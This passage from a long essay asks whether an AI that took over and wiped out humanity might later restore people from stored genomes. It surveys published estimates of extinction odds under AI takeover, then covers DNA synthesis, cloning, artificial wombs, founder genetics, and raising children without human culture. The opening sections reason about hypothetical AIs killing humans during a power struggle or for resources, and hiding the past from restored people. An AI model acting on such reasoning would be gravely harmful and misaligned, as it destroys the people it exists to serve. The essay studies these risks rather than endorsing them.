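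He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little themselves or because others, such as aliens, would reward them for it. If they did, he sees about a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, or they might be racing one another. They might also never get around to acting on the motivation, since people and organizations hardly ever act on tiny priorities unrelated to their other work. That leaves a roughly 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough.

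After further adjustments, he gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and 5% for killing during the takeover, so he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if a takeover happens. He expects about half of all people to die on average.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepts the reasoning but puts the chance of even slight concern for people at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter gives about 1% to concern left over from training, 1% to deals with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10% to dealings with aliens. The figure for training is low because the commenter thinks an AI would care about people for their own sake only if alignment work had gone very well, in which case there would have been no takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and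 suffices from about 70% to 12%. The two largely agree about the resources needed to keep people alive but disagree about how training shapes an AI's goals, and nobody has yet observed the goals of a superintelligent AI.

Greenblatt's estimate covers only the people alive now and what follows from them. He counts a takeover as extinction if it leads to every human's death within 300 years, and he sets aside cases in which an AI later creates humans who "aren't really downstream" of us. That clearly excludes people an AI simulates or invents independently. Children grown from the vault are harder to place, because their genomes came from living people. Either way, the 25% does not measure how often an AI that had killed everyone would later bring humans back.

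His point about tiny priorities suggests that restoration might not happen often. An expanding AI has to decide what to do about the billions of people in its way, but it could leave a vault of genomes untouched forever without deciding to.

### Alive or in storage

An AI with a use for humans might not need them alive. Soares argued for expecting an indifferent AI to kill everyone, because living things are a source of energy and people might build a second AI that could compete with the first. Christiano replied in the comments that killing people would gain the AI only something like a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people happily spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thought AIs were more likely to kill humanity while fighting one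 another, when a lead of a few days could decide which AI got most of the resources.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he would not count an improved copy as survival. He pointed out that people who set out to preserve nature might also redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI that set out to preserve humanity could likewise end up with a "facsimile". He also found it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He listed "alien restorations" among the exotic afterlives he considered at least possible, but he saw no reason to mention them every time he warned that people would die.

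One commenter said that living in an alien zoo would be much the same as the AI taking the rest of the universe and leaving us alone. Another objected that most people care more about whether they and their families die than about who gets the galaxies, so it matters whether "everyone will die" is literally true. The same commenter saw no need to kill people for safety, since even several superintelligent police officers for each human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

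On Greenblatt's figures, storage could take a thousandth of the resources needed to keep people alive, but both would take so little that the AI's choice would probably depend on why it wanted them. An AI keeping humans to sell would have no reason to keep them awake, but one that cared even slightly about what they wanted would have a strong reason to do so, since most people would refuse to have their brains scanned and their bodies destroyed. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival only if the person agreed to it or would agree after thinking it over.

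Stored brains would be a much richer record than genomes, since they might preserve what people knew and remembered. But while the brains were stored, there would be no living humans. An alien buyer who woke them up or built them new bodies would be the restorer, and the AI that sold them would have been their custodian.

### Killing first and restoring later

If sparing humans takes so few resources, then an AI that cares enough to restore them should usually have spared them. Restoration would then happen mainly when the restorer came to care, or became able to help, after everyone had died. Later species and alien visitors fit this description because they would not have been there at the time. So does the AI in the running case, provided that it was too weak to stop the pandemic or protect anyone from it.

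An AI that wants humans to exist might still not spare the living if it doesn't mind which humans exist. Sparing them would delay the start of its expansion, while copying their genomes would take almost no resources. Once the AI controlled thousands of stars, a few towns of new people would use a tiny share of what it had. Considering only delay and resources, it should let everyone die and make replacements later. Such an AI would have some concern for humanity, but that concern wouldn't help anyone alive today.

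In *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) suggests that an AI that destroyed the ecosystem humans depend on would have to rebuild it as well as recreating humans, which might take more resources than leaving it alone. Chakrabarti adds that restored humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI. That seems right if they knew what had happened, but an AI that raised them from birth could choose not to tell them.

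An AI might also care about living people and kill them anyway in a struggle for power. While its victory is in doubt, sparing them could mean losing everything, so a slight concern wouldn't stop it. The same concern could be enough to make it restore humans later, when it was secure and they posed no threat. Greenblatt's 5% for extinction during a takeover is a rough guide to how likely this could be. Some of his 15% for industrial expansion belongs here too, since it includes AIs that were racing one another and could not risk slowing down.

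Equally, an AI that would have spared us might never restore us. A commenter on Soares's post thinks that AIs trained on human culture could well come to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing humans alone, but it would not want to create humans if there were none. With values like these, the AI in the running case might have done its best to save people from the pandemic, failed, and then never opened the vault.

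A later species or an AI might restore humans without any concern for them. The species might want living specimens for research, and the AI might want something to show or sell to aliens. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025) proposes broadcasting a warning about dangerous AI to other civilizations now, and asking them to treat an AI better if it has treated its creators well. This would give an AI another motive to restore humans. One commenter objected that the signal would almost certainly not get through, given the distances and the energy required. The reply was that the signal only needs to make the AI on Earth unsure whether anyone is listening.

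An AI that had already killed its creators might restore some humans to improve its reputation. Chakrabarti warns that aliens may be able to tell a restored humanity from one that was never wiped out, since human radio signals have been leaving Earth for decades. In the running example, they would have detected a ten-thousand-year gap in those signals.

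## From a stored genome to a living population

To bring humans back, the AI in the running case would have to start with a text file, write it out as DNA, pack the DNA into chromosomes, put the chromosomes into a cell that can grow into an embryo, and keep the embryo alive until birth. Nobody can yet do all of this for any mammal. In 2025, when Wellcome, a British charitable foundation, announced a project to synthesize human DNA, the developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge welcomed it but pointed out that no one was proposing to make synthetic people. "We have no idea how to do this," he said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a Wellcome announcement*, and he thought it would probably be very unsafe.

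### Writing the DNA

Chemists make DNA in short strands, which biologists then join into longer ones, usually inside living microbes. The genome of the synthetic bacterium that Craig Venter's team made in 2010 had about a million letters. The natural genome of baker's yeast has 12 million, and yeast cells, like ours, keep their DNA in a nucleus. An international consortium began work on a synthetic yeast genome in 2006 and announced the last of its 16 chromosomes in January 2025, according to *Synthesising success* (Goold, 2025). One set of human chromosomes is about 250 times as long as the natural yeast genome.

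Progress with human DNA has been much more limited. In *De novo assembly and delivery of synthetic megabase-scale human DNA*, Liu and colleagues built a stretch of 1.14 million letters, about 0.04% of one set. The Synthetic Human Genome Project (SynHG), which Lovell-Badge was discussing, has £10 million and aims to build a whole chromosome in five to ten years. That chromosome would be about 2% of a person's DNA, according to BioNews' *Synthetic human genome project launched in the UK*. A full genome is expected to take decades, according to Wellcome's *Researchers take first steps to creating synthetic human genomes*, but that is a short time compared with the ten thousand years the AI would already have waited.

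SynHG's method would be harder for the AI to copy than its timetable. Human chromosomes are too large to assemble in microbes, so the team plans to move a natural human chromosome into a mouse stem cell, replace its DNA with synthetic DNA, and move the result into a human cell, which then loses its own copy. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Transplant of human chromosomes marks first step in genome synthesis project* reports that the researchers have moved natural chromosomes into mouse cells and back without damaging them, but they have not yet replaced the DNA in between. The method needs a human chromosome to start from and a living human cell to receive the result. A vault of digital genomes contains neither, so the AI would have to assemble its chromosomes some other way, perhaps by rewriting those of an ape.

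The AI would also have to write DNA very accurately. A child usually has about 70 new mutations across the six billion letters of both chromosome sets, or one in roughly 90 million letters. If the AI made one mistake per million letters, each person would have 6,000. Most would do nothing, because most of the genome doesn't code for proteins, but a few could be serious. The AI could read the finished DNA and throw away the faulty pieces, as biologists do now.

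Lovell-Badge said that researchers still know relatively little about some parts of the genome, including the repetitive DNA at the ends and centres of chromosomes. A restorer wouldn't need to understand those parts if it could copy them exactly. But most published genomes omit them or contain errors in them, because the usual sequencing machines read DNA in pieces too short to place within long repeats. The AI could fill the gaps from a complete reference sequence, but everyone would then be alike in those places.

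### Chromosomes and chemical marks

In a cell, DNA is wound around proteins called histones, which also carry epigenetic marks. Each chromosome also needs a working centromere, the part that the cell pulls on to separate the chromosome's two copies when it divides. A human centromere works only if certain proteins are already attached to it, so the right sequence isn't enough. Cells pass that arrangement of proteins on at each division. Biologists can now start a centromere on an artificial human chromosome, using a piece of DNA about 750,000 letters long, but they rely on living cells to do it.

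Cells can add many of the other marks on their own. Liu and colleagues put their bare synthetic DNA into very early mouse embryos, and by the one-cell stage it had acquired mouse histones and the chemical tags known as DNA methylation. If human DNA behaves similarly in a suitable egg, the AI won't have to place millions of tags itself.

An AI building an embryo from a stored genome would have to add some of the chemical tags that DNA normally carries. About a hundred human genes are imprinted: a person normally uses only the mother's copy or only the father's, and tags added in the egg or sperm mark which copy is which. An embryo does not develop if both its sets of chromosomes carry the father's tags. This happens naturally in a complete hydatidiform mole, a growth in the womb that usually forms when a sperm enters an egg with no working DNA of its own and the sperm's chromosomes double.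 The cells have the normal 46 chromosomes, but they form abnormal placental tissue and no baby. Geneticists used cells from such a mole to produce the first complete human sequence in 2022. If an AI built two copies of that sequence and left the tags as they were in the mole, the embryo would not develop into a child.

Experiments on mice suggest that a restorer could fix this. In 2025, Yanchang Wei's team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University removed the DNA from a mouse egg, replaced it with the DNA of two sperm, and edited the marks at seven imprinted regions. The team transferred 259 such embryos to female mice, and two grew into adults. Humans would need different edits, and a restorer couldn't tell where to make them from the DNA sequence alone. But geneticists have published maps of the human marks, which the vault's library could include.

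### Finding an egg

The human egg supplies the embryo's mitochondria and the proteins and RNA that sustain it for about three days, until its own genes take over. The picture key on the Southampton disc includes an instruction to use "a living but emptied donor cell", as Kazansky explains in the University of Southampton's *Preserving DNA in everlasting memory crystals*. Such a cell may be the hardest thing to find after an extinction.

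Human mitochondrial DNA has only 16,569 letters, so writing it would be easy. Making mitochondria would be harder, because cells get new ones only by dividing the ones they have. Most of the proteins in a mitochondrion also come from genes in the nucleus, so the two sets of DNA have to work together. The mitochondria in any human egg would probably work with a preserved human genome. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight babies born after they had moved the parents' nuclear DNA into donated eggs with healthy mitochondria. Those eggs came from living donors, and after extinction there would be none.

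Without human eggs, the AI would have to try animal eggs. Biologists often clone one kind of animal using the eggs of another. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes two wild horses cloned with the eggs of domestic horses, which also carried the foals. Wani, Vettical and Hong (2017), in *First cloned Bactrian camel (Camelus bactrianus) calf*, used one-humped dromedaries in the same way to clone a two-humped camel. In both cases, the two kinds of animal are closely related enough to interbreed.

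Humans have no living relative as close as that. In 1997, Lesley Kenyon and Carlos Moraes replaced the mitochondrial DNA in human cells with that of other primates. The cells could use oxygen again with chimpanzee, bonobo or gorilla mitochondria, but not with those of an orangutan. In 2009, Young Chung, Robert Lanza and colleagues put human nuclei into the eggs of more distant relatives, cows and rabbits, and the embryos failed to switch on the genes they needed. A chimpanzee's egg might therefore work, but a cow's almost certainly wouldn't. Even for chimpanzees, the 1997 experiment showed only that cultured cells could use oxygen, not that an embryo could develop into a healthy baby.

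People who want to recreate the mammoth have worse sequences than the AI would, but the mammoth has a living relative, the Asian elephant. Their ancestors split about six million years ago, roughly when ours split from the chimpanzee's. If chimpanzees outlived us, the AI would have about as good a source of eggs as the mammoth's restorers do. But chimpanzees catch many human respiratory diseases, so a virus that killed every human might have killed them too. If a species that evolves in 100 million years tried to recreate us, even the primates alive then could be too distantly related to us to supply eggs.

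Biologists might one day not need eggs. In 2023, Jacob Hanna's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel grew embryo models without egg or sperm, using human stem cells that organized themselves into something like a 14-day-old embryo. Nobody has grown a baby of any species from such a model. In the same year, a team in Shanghai transferred models made from monkey cells into eight female monkeys. Three showed signs of early pregnancy, but no fetus developed. Even if the method worked, it would need living human stem cells, which a digital record also lacks.

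One living human cell would therefore help the AI greatly. Biologists can already turn skin cells into stem cells and grow them more or less indefinitely. Such cells could supply human mitochondria, receive synthetic chromosomes, and perhaps become eggs. Researchers first turned mouse stem cells into eggs entirely in the laboratory in 2016. If the AI had only an ape cell, it could try replacing the chromosomes and letting the cell gradually rebuild itself. Venter's team did this with bacteria, putting the synthetic genome of one species into a cell of another, and the descendants soon had only the proteins that the new genome specified. But bacteria have no mitochondria, whereas the ape cell's mitochondria would also need replacing. If no cell with a nucleus had survived, the AI would have to make an egg from raw chemicals, and nobody has made anything close to one that way.

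### Carrying a pregnancy

A human embryo also needs somewhere to grow for 38 weeks. An ape might be able to carry it, but a newborn chimpanzee weighs only about half as much as a human baby and has a much smaller head. Even if the ape's body accepted the pregnancy, the AI would probably have to deliver the child early by caesarean section and keep it in an incubator.

Artificial wombs can so far replace only the end of a pregnancy. In 2017, Emily Partridge and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in sealed bags of fluid. At the start, the lambs' lungs were about as developed as those of a human fetus at 23 or 24 weeks. The lambs' own hearts pumped blood through the umbilical cord to a machine that added oxygen. A much younger human fetus would be very difficult to support this way because its blood vessels are too small to connect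 safely.

Researchers have also worked forwards from the start of development, growing human embryos in dishes for about 13 days. They stopped partly because of the common legal and ethical limit of 14 days. Hanna's group grew mouse embryos outside the womb from day 5 to day 11 of a pregnancy that lasts about 20 days. The embryos then became too big to get enough oxygen without a blood supply from a placenta.

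The most premature babies to survive were born about 19 weeks after fertilization (21 weeks as doctors count, from the mother's last period). If a restorer could grow an embryo in a dish for two weeks and keep a baby alive from week 19, the restorer would still need a womb, or a substitute for one, for the 17 weeks in between. Those weeks are nearly half the pregnancy, and most of the organs form during them.

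A baby also gets many of its first gut bacteria from its mother, and some of these help it to digest milk. The record could help here, since bacterial genomes are the only whole genomes that biologists can already synthesize and bring to life. Technology Networks reports that the Southampton team hopes to archive DNA from the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body.

The lack of human eggs and wombs may be temporary. If the AI managed to produce even a few healthy girls, those who were willing could, as adults, donate eggs for the other genomes in the vault and carry the pregnancies. The AI might then need an ape or a machine for only the first generation.

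### Starting from something frozen

Starting with a frozen embryo skips every step before pregnancy, because the embryo already has human mitochondria and chromosomes with the right chemical marks, and has begun to develop. Thaddeus Daniel Pierce, born in Ohio on 26 July 2025, came from the longest-frozen embryo known to have produced a live birth. It was created in May 1994. Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives its age as 31 years and 56 days, which seems to include the pregnancy. *Couple Welcomes Baby From 1994 Embryo in Rare ‘Embryo Adoption’ (2025)* gives 11,148 days, or about 30 and a half years, which matches the time from the embryo's creation to its transfer in November 2024. Of the clinic's three embryos from the same batch, one stopped growing and only one of the other two became a baby.

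We can infer little from the thirty-year figure about how long stored embryos can survive, because IVF itself is less than fifty years old. Even so, radiation would probably kill the embryos in a shallow vault before the AI in the running case opened it.

Frozen body cells are less useful than embryos because they still need an egg, but they can come from adults and have produced healthy animals decades later. The cloned Przewalski's horses came from cells frozen in 1980. An AI that kept running could stop radiation damage from building up by thawing the cells every few centuries, growing new ones and freezing those. Only living cells would grow, and the AI could check them for mutations against the digital genomes. Researchers have kept HeLa cells, a line from Henrietta Lacks's tumour, growing since 1951, though those cells have changed too much to be used for making a person.

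The best vault might therefore combine a few dozen embryos, or a well-kept stock of cells, with thousands of digital genomes. The embryos could provide the first women, and the genomes could add genetic diversity.

### The bucardo, the wolves and the groundsel

The 2003 attempt to clone the bucardo, an extinct subspecies of ibex, shows how much can go wrong even with frozen cells and a close living relative. *First birth of an animal from an extinct subspecies (2009)* describes two experiments, both using skin cells taken in 1999 from the last bucardo, a female that died the next year. The team put nuclei from these cells into domestic goat eggs with their own nuclei removed. The surrogate mothers were Spanish ibex or ibex-goat hybrids.

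| | First experiment | Second experiment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryos made | 285 | 154 | 439 |
| Embryos transferred | 54 | 154 | 208 |
| Surrogate mothers | 13 | 44 | 57 |

Seven of the 57 surrogates became pregnant and one carried to term, but her kid lived only a few minutes. That is one birth from 208 transferred embryos, about 0.5%. Even if the kid had lived, it would have had no male bucardo to mate with.

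Cloning has improved since then. In *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025) counted 56 species and subspecies in which at least one clone had been born or hatched, and found reports of healthy adults for 50 of them. Usually fewer than 3% of transferred embryos lead to a birth, but adjusting chemical marks has raised this to about 23% in mice and cattle. Clones that survive the first days generally live as long as other animals. Novak and colleagues work mostly in conservation and favour more cloning, but they report that all five efforts that failed to produce a healthy adult had used another species' eggs. An AI that depended on ape eggs would be attempting this riskier kind of cloning.

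To produce a hundred babies, the AI would have to transfer about 5,000 embryos at a success rate of 2%, or about 430 at 23%. Most of the failures would be early miscarriages, but some babies would probably die as the bucardo did. A careful restorer would first practise on other mammals for as long as necessary.

Colossal's "dire wolves" had a better survival rate but were a much less ambitious attempt to copy a genome. The company edited grey wolf blood cells at about 20 places and cloned them using dog eggs and dog surrogates. *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction* reports two live births from 45 embryos, and a third pup came from a later batch. Coyne (2026) notes in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”* that grey wolves and dire wolves differ at about 12 million DNA letters. If each edit changed one letter, Colossal made 0.0002% of the changes a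 full conversion would need. Converting a chimpanzee genome into a human one would take about 35 million single-letter changes, plus many larger ones.

*Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), from the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Canid Specialist Group, which covers wild dogs, wolves and foxes, praised Colossal's work with blood cells as a significant breakthrough. But the group would not call the animals dire wolves or even proxies for them, and found no evidence that they looked like dire wolves, according to The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, has also said that they are grey wolves, in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*. The company announced two more pups on 1 December 2026, making five. The method has now worked repeatedly, but nobody has yet used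 it to copy more than a tiny part of an extinct animal's genome.

The York groundsel came back far more easily. Botanists discovered this yellow-flowered weed, a natural hybrid that had become a separate species, in York in 1979. It disappeared from the wild in 1991, but researchers had saved some seed, which went to the Millennium Seed Bank in Sussex. About thirty years later, growers working with the government agency Natural England sowed 100 seeds, and 98 came up. The plants soon produced enough seed to sow around the city again.

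A seed has its own food supply and needs only soil and water. York groundsel can also fertilize itself, so a single plant can start a population. A frozen human embryo needs a womb, and the adult it becomes needs a partner who is not a close relative.

### One set of chromosomes or two

A working copy of a gene on one set of chromosomes often makes up for a faulty copy on the other. A recessive variant does harm only when both copies have it. Most people carry several harmful recessive variants without knowing it.

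The Southampton disc probably holds only one set of Kazansky's chromosomes. The University of Southampton gives the genome's length as about three billion letters, which is one set, and neither the university's announcement nor Kazansky's interview with Technology Networks mentions a second. The disc's marks also suggest a single set, because each records only one letter. If Kazansky had inherited an A from his mother and a G from his father at some position, the team would have had to write two sequences to keep both.

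If an AI had only one set of human chromosomes to work from, it could duplicate the set and put both copies into an egg. The resulting person would have two identical copies of every gene, so a faulty gene would have no working version to make up for it. The person would also have to be female, because doubling the set produces either two X chromosomes or two Ys, and no one can survive without an X.

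Geneticists measure this kind of uniformity with the inbreeding coefficient, *F*. It is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene are both copies of a single one in an ancestor. For the child of unrelated parents *F* is close to 0, for the child of first cousins it is 1/16, and for a person built from one doubled set it is 1. In 1994, Alan Bittles and James Neel estimated that the children of first cousins were about 4.4 percentage points more likely than other children to die between late pregnancy and the age of ten or so. If each increase in *F* cuts survival by the same proportion, the share who survive these extra risks is roughly

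*e*^(−0.7*F*).

For a doubled set, that comes to about 50%. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the data on cousins, and it leaves out earlier miscarriages, later illness and infertility. Trying again with the same set wouldn't improve the AI's chances, because every copy would have the same faults.

The AI could avoid the problem by using chromosome sets from two different people, which would make the new person genetically like their child. The Southampton disc might just allow this, because it also has data from the public reference genome. If that sequence is complete, the AI could pair it with Kazansky's. A thousand single sets from different people would be enough for 500 ordinary people with two sets each.

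Two sets are still too few for a population. Suppose the AI uses one donor's record to build both a man and a woman. The donor would have to be male, since a woman's record has no Y chromosome. At a given gene, the donor and both new people have copies *a* and *b*. Their child gets *a* from both parents a quarter of the time and *b* from both a quarter of the time, so the child's two copies are the same half the time, and *F* = 1/2. The offspring of a self-fertilizing plant have the same coefficient. By the formula above, about 30% of the couple's children would die from the extra risks.

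The French project that plans to send the genomes of a man and a woman to the Moon would do better for one generation. If the two donors are unrelated, their children have *F* = 0. But those children could have children only with their brothers and sisters, so the grandchildren would have *F* = 1/4, and about 16% would die from the extra risks.

### How many founders are enough

A founder is someone whose genes start a new population. Conservation biologists often measure how much variation a group of founders preserves by picking two copies of a gene at random and asking how likely they are to differ. With *N* unrelated founders there are 2*N* copies. When the founders' descendants draw two copies at random from that pool, the chance of drawing the same one twice is 1/(2*N*). Otherwise the two are as likely to differ as any two copies were in the old population. So the founders keep

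1 − 1/(2*N*)

of the expected variation.

Rare variants are much more likely to disappear. If 1% of the gene copies in the old population had a particular variant, the chance that none of the *N* founders has it is 0.99^(2*N*).

| Founders | Expected variation kept | Chance of losing a 1% variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 75% | 96% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | Almost none |

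Ten founders would keep a larger share of the expected variation than of the rare variants. Losing the rare variants that cause disease would not matter, but others affect how people resist infections, and a population without them may be more vulnerable to the next pandemic. The 1000 Genomes Project included about 2,500 unrelated people who, as founders, would keep 99.98% of the expected variation and almost all the variants found in 1% of genome copies.

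The population also has to grow quickly. If ten founders had ten children in all, and each later generation stayed at ten, the population would lose about another 5% of its remaining genetic variation each generation. After ten generations, only about 57% of the original variation would be left. Przewalski's horses, all descended from 12 founders, did better because people bred them up to about 3,000 animals.

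The AI has an advantage over most breeders, because its founders don't all have to be alive at the same time. Every living black-footed ferret descended from seven animals until conservationists cloned an eighth, which had died in 1988 and left no descendants. Novak and colleagues report that the clone had two kits in 2024. By the formula, an eighth founder raises the share of variation kept from 92.9% to 93.8%, if all eight contribute equally. The AI could add thousands of human founders this way. It could start with only as many babies as it could look after properly, then create more from other stored genomes once the first had grown up.

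## Raising the first generation and rebuilding a culture

If the AI in the running case produces healthy babies, it has to bring them up. Turchin and Denkenberger assume that recreating humans would be ethical if the finder restored human culture along with them. They write that a person raised without it "cannot be regarded as a true human" and give feral children as an example. This is why they want the record to contain long recordings of family life. They expect the finder to use advanced AI to model the surroundings children need.

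"A true human" could mean a member of the species, someone who has developed as people normally do, or someone who carries on the culture of the people who died.

It is hard to believe that upbringing decides who belongs to *Homo sapiens*. In 1970 the authorities in Los Angeles County found a 13-year-old girl, whom researchers called Genie. Her father had kept her shut in a bedroom, often tied down, for most of her life, and she could say only a few words. If upbringing decided membership in the species, she would not yet have belonged to it, but her doctors saw a badly neglected human child.

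Children who have never heard of Bach, Islam or cricket can't carry on those parts of human culture, but that doesn't make them any less human than the first people to reach Australia, who had never heard of them either.

Whether children can develop normally without human culture is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what their upbringing lacks.

### Growing up in an institution

Romania's institutions for young children gave them food and shelter but very little individual attention. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001, and Jenna Somers, writing for Vanderbilt University, calls it the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. According to *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*, the researchers recruited 136 children, aged 6 to 30 months, from all six of Bucharest's institutions for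 young children. They randomly assigned half to foster families. The others received the usual care, which for some meant moving to a family later. The researchers also followed 72 children who had never lived in an institution.

*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports IQ scores for 135 participants at age 18. The mean was 64.7 in the group assigned to usual care, 73.5 in the foster care group and 94.8 among those who had never lived in an institution. Because children were randomly assigned to foster care or usual care, the difference of about nine points between those groups is good evidence that foster care helped. That difference remained nearly 14 years after the project had handed its foster homes over to the local authorities. Early months in an institution may account for much of the gap of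 about 21 points between the foster care group and those who had never lived in an institution, but these groups may also have differed in nutrition and prenatal care.

The children in the institutions heard Romanian every day and lived in a capital city, so they had contact with human culture, but they lacked adults who paid attention to them. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care in early childhood accounted for about half of foster care's effect on IQ. In a separate analysis, the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver accounted for 71% of it. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. The foster programme aimed only to give the children better care, not to raise their IQ.

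A restorer could therefore follow Turchin and Denkenberger's advice about culture and still harm the children. If it raised a thousand babies in a hall with films on the walls and only a few machines to feed them, the children would be growing up in an institution. A restorer with enough machines could instead give each child their own caregiver, which would never get tired or leave.

Nobody knows whether a machine would be an adequate substitute for human parents. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys with cloth-covered dummies instead of mothers. The monkeys clung to the dummies when they were frightened, but many grew up unable to mate normally, and many of the females that did have babies ignored or attacked them. A machine that responded to a child would probably do much better than a dummy. Even so, the AI should wait to see how the first children treat their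 own babies before it judges the upbringing a success.

### A language that children made

Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua rarely met one another. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek report in *Children creating core properties of language* (2004) that no sign language developed among them, and that those who were too old for school when schools opened later still had no language decades afterwards. At home, they often used "home signs", gestures they had worked out with hearing relatives.

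A special school in Managua then began to take more deaf children. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, it had about 50 in 1979 and 251 by 1983. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success. But the children gestured to one another on the buses and in the school grounds, and they developed those gestures into a new language.

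In *Children Creating Language*, Senghas and Coppola (2001) tested whether the grammar of Nicaraguan Sign Language came from children or from older, more experienced signers. They showed 24 signers a two-minute cartoon, filmed them retelling the story, and counted how often the signers linked signs by making them in the same place. If a signer makes both "see" and "pay" towards the left, for example, the person who was seen is also the person who was paid. Signers who had joined the community after 1983 did this 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for the earlier signers they had learned from. The increase came entirely from newcomers who had arrived by the age of ten. Those who arrived as teenagers linked signs this way no more often than their predecessors.

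Senghas, Kita and Özyürek later studied how 30 Nicaraguan signers described movements such as rolling down a hill. In the gestures they made while speaking, hearing Nicaraguans always showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. Signers who had joined the signing community before 1984 made separate signs for the two, one after the other, in 27% of their descriptions. That rose to 78% among those who joined between 1984 and 1993, and was 73% among later arrivals. Separate signs are useful because a signer can recombine them to describe something new. The hearing people's gestures didn't separate the two, so the children must have introduced the change themselves.

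Children with human genomes can apparently create grammar without being taught, but they need other people to use the language with. Home signers are deaf people whose gestures no one else uses as a main language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* concludes that a lifetime of watching other people had not taught adult home signers that others can hold false beliefs.

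The children also need younger children to follow them. Senghas and Coppola suggest that creating a language takes longer than one childhood, so each group has to build on what the last one created. If the AI made all its babies in one year, the language might stop developing until those babies had children of their own. Making a few dozen babies every year for a decade would be closer to what happened at the Managua school.

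The Managua children still had a good deal of culture around them, because they went home to families who cooked, worked and prayed, and who gestured to them. The language they made was new, and nothing in their genomes could have led them to Spanish.

### Finches that taught themselves to sing

It would be unethical to raise children without language to see what their grandchildren would speak, but researchers have done a similar experiment with zebra finches. Young males learn to sing by copying adult males. A male that grows up without hearing an adult male still sings, but his song is noisy and irregular, and he often stretches or stutters the notes. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) studied what happens when young males learn from such birds.

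The researchers put each isolated male in a soundproof box with one unrelated young male as his pupil. Some of those pupils grew up to teach pupils of their own, and this continued for up to five generations. The pupils copied almost every note, but they corrected the oddest features. They shortened notes that lasted longer than about 230 milliseconds. If a teacher repeated one note over and over, his pupils reduced it to 20–30% of the song.

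Fehér and colleagues gave each song a score for three features. Their average scores show how much of the difference between isolated and wild-type birds the pupils made up:

| Feature | First 13 pupils | 8 pupils from later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the sound at each moment | 59% | 75% |
| How long the sound stays the same | 57% | 77% |
| Rhythm | 31% | 44% |

The researchers conclude that the songs approached the wild type within three to four generations, although the second feature still clearly differed from the wild type in the later pupils. They also started a colony with one isolated male and three females in a converted refrigerator. Its songs also moved toward the wild type, and there the rhythm improved most.

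Their explanation is a simple model:

pupil's song = *c* × teacher's song + the pupil's own tendencies

If *c* were 1, pupils would copy their teachers without bias, and small errors would build up until the song could take any form. If *c* is less than 1, the first teacher's influence fades with each generation, and the birds' shared tendencies pull the song back towards the same form.

Fehér and colleagues compare their finches to the children in Managua. In both cases, learners improved on what they heard or saw and recovered a general form, but none of the specific content that had been lost. The finches came to sing like zebra finches, but they could not recover the tunes of their founders' original colony. For humans, four generations would take about a century. By then the AI's people would surely have a full language even if it had taught them nothing, but they would not have calculus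 and might not know how to make bread.

### When instructions are not enough

The record would have to supply the rest, but it would lack some tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pass on by practice and example without fully writing it down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published a study of tacit knowledge among nuclear weapons designers, based partly on interviews at the American weapons laboratories. The designers had physics textbooks, test data and powerful computer programs, but they still relied on judgement, learned over years beside older colleagues, to decide how far to trust a program's prediction about a new design. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work and died without training successors, nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them.

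They pointed to the countries that built the bomb after the United States. The physicist and spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their own until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, yet Britain's own programme, begun in 1947, took more than five years to reach a test, longer than the whole wartime project. Missing tacit knowledge explains only part of these delays, because both countries also had to build the factories that make plutonium. Since both succeeded, missing know-how seems to cause delay more often than permanent loss when skilled people know that something is possible.

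The US government made Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads, until 1989 and then closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new Fogbank had faults. They eventually traced these to an ingredient that modern suppliers purified more thoroughly. The original workers had never known that their process depended on an impurity in that ingredient.

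Better interviews with the workers would not have solved that problem, because they didn't know about the impurity. Raising a child may also depend on things that nobody knows are important. Until recently, for example, no childcare manual would have told a finder to pass on a mother's gut bacteria. The engineers could tell that their Fogbank was faulty because they knew how it was supposed to behave, but an AI with no living humans to compare its children with might not notice what was wrong for years. Long, unedited films of ordinary families could help, because they would show things that the people filming had not thought important.

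### Languages without native speakers

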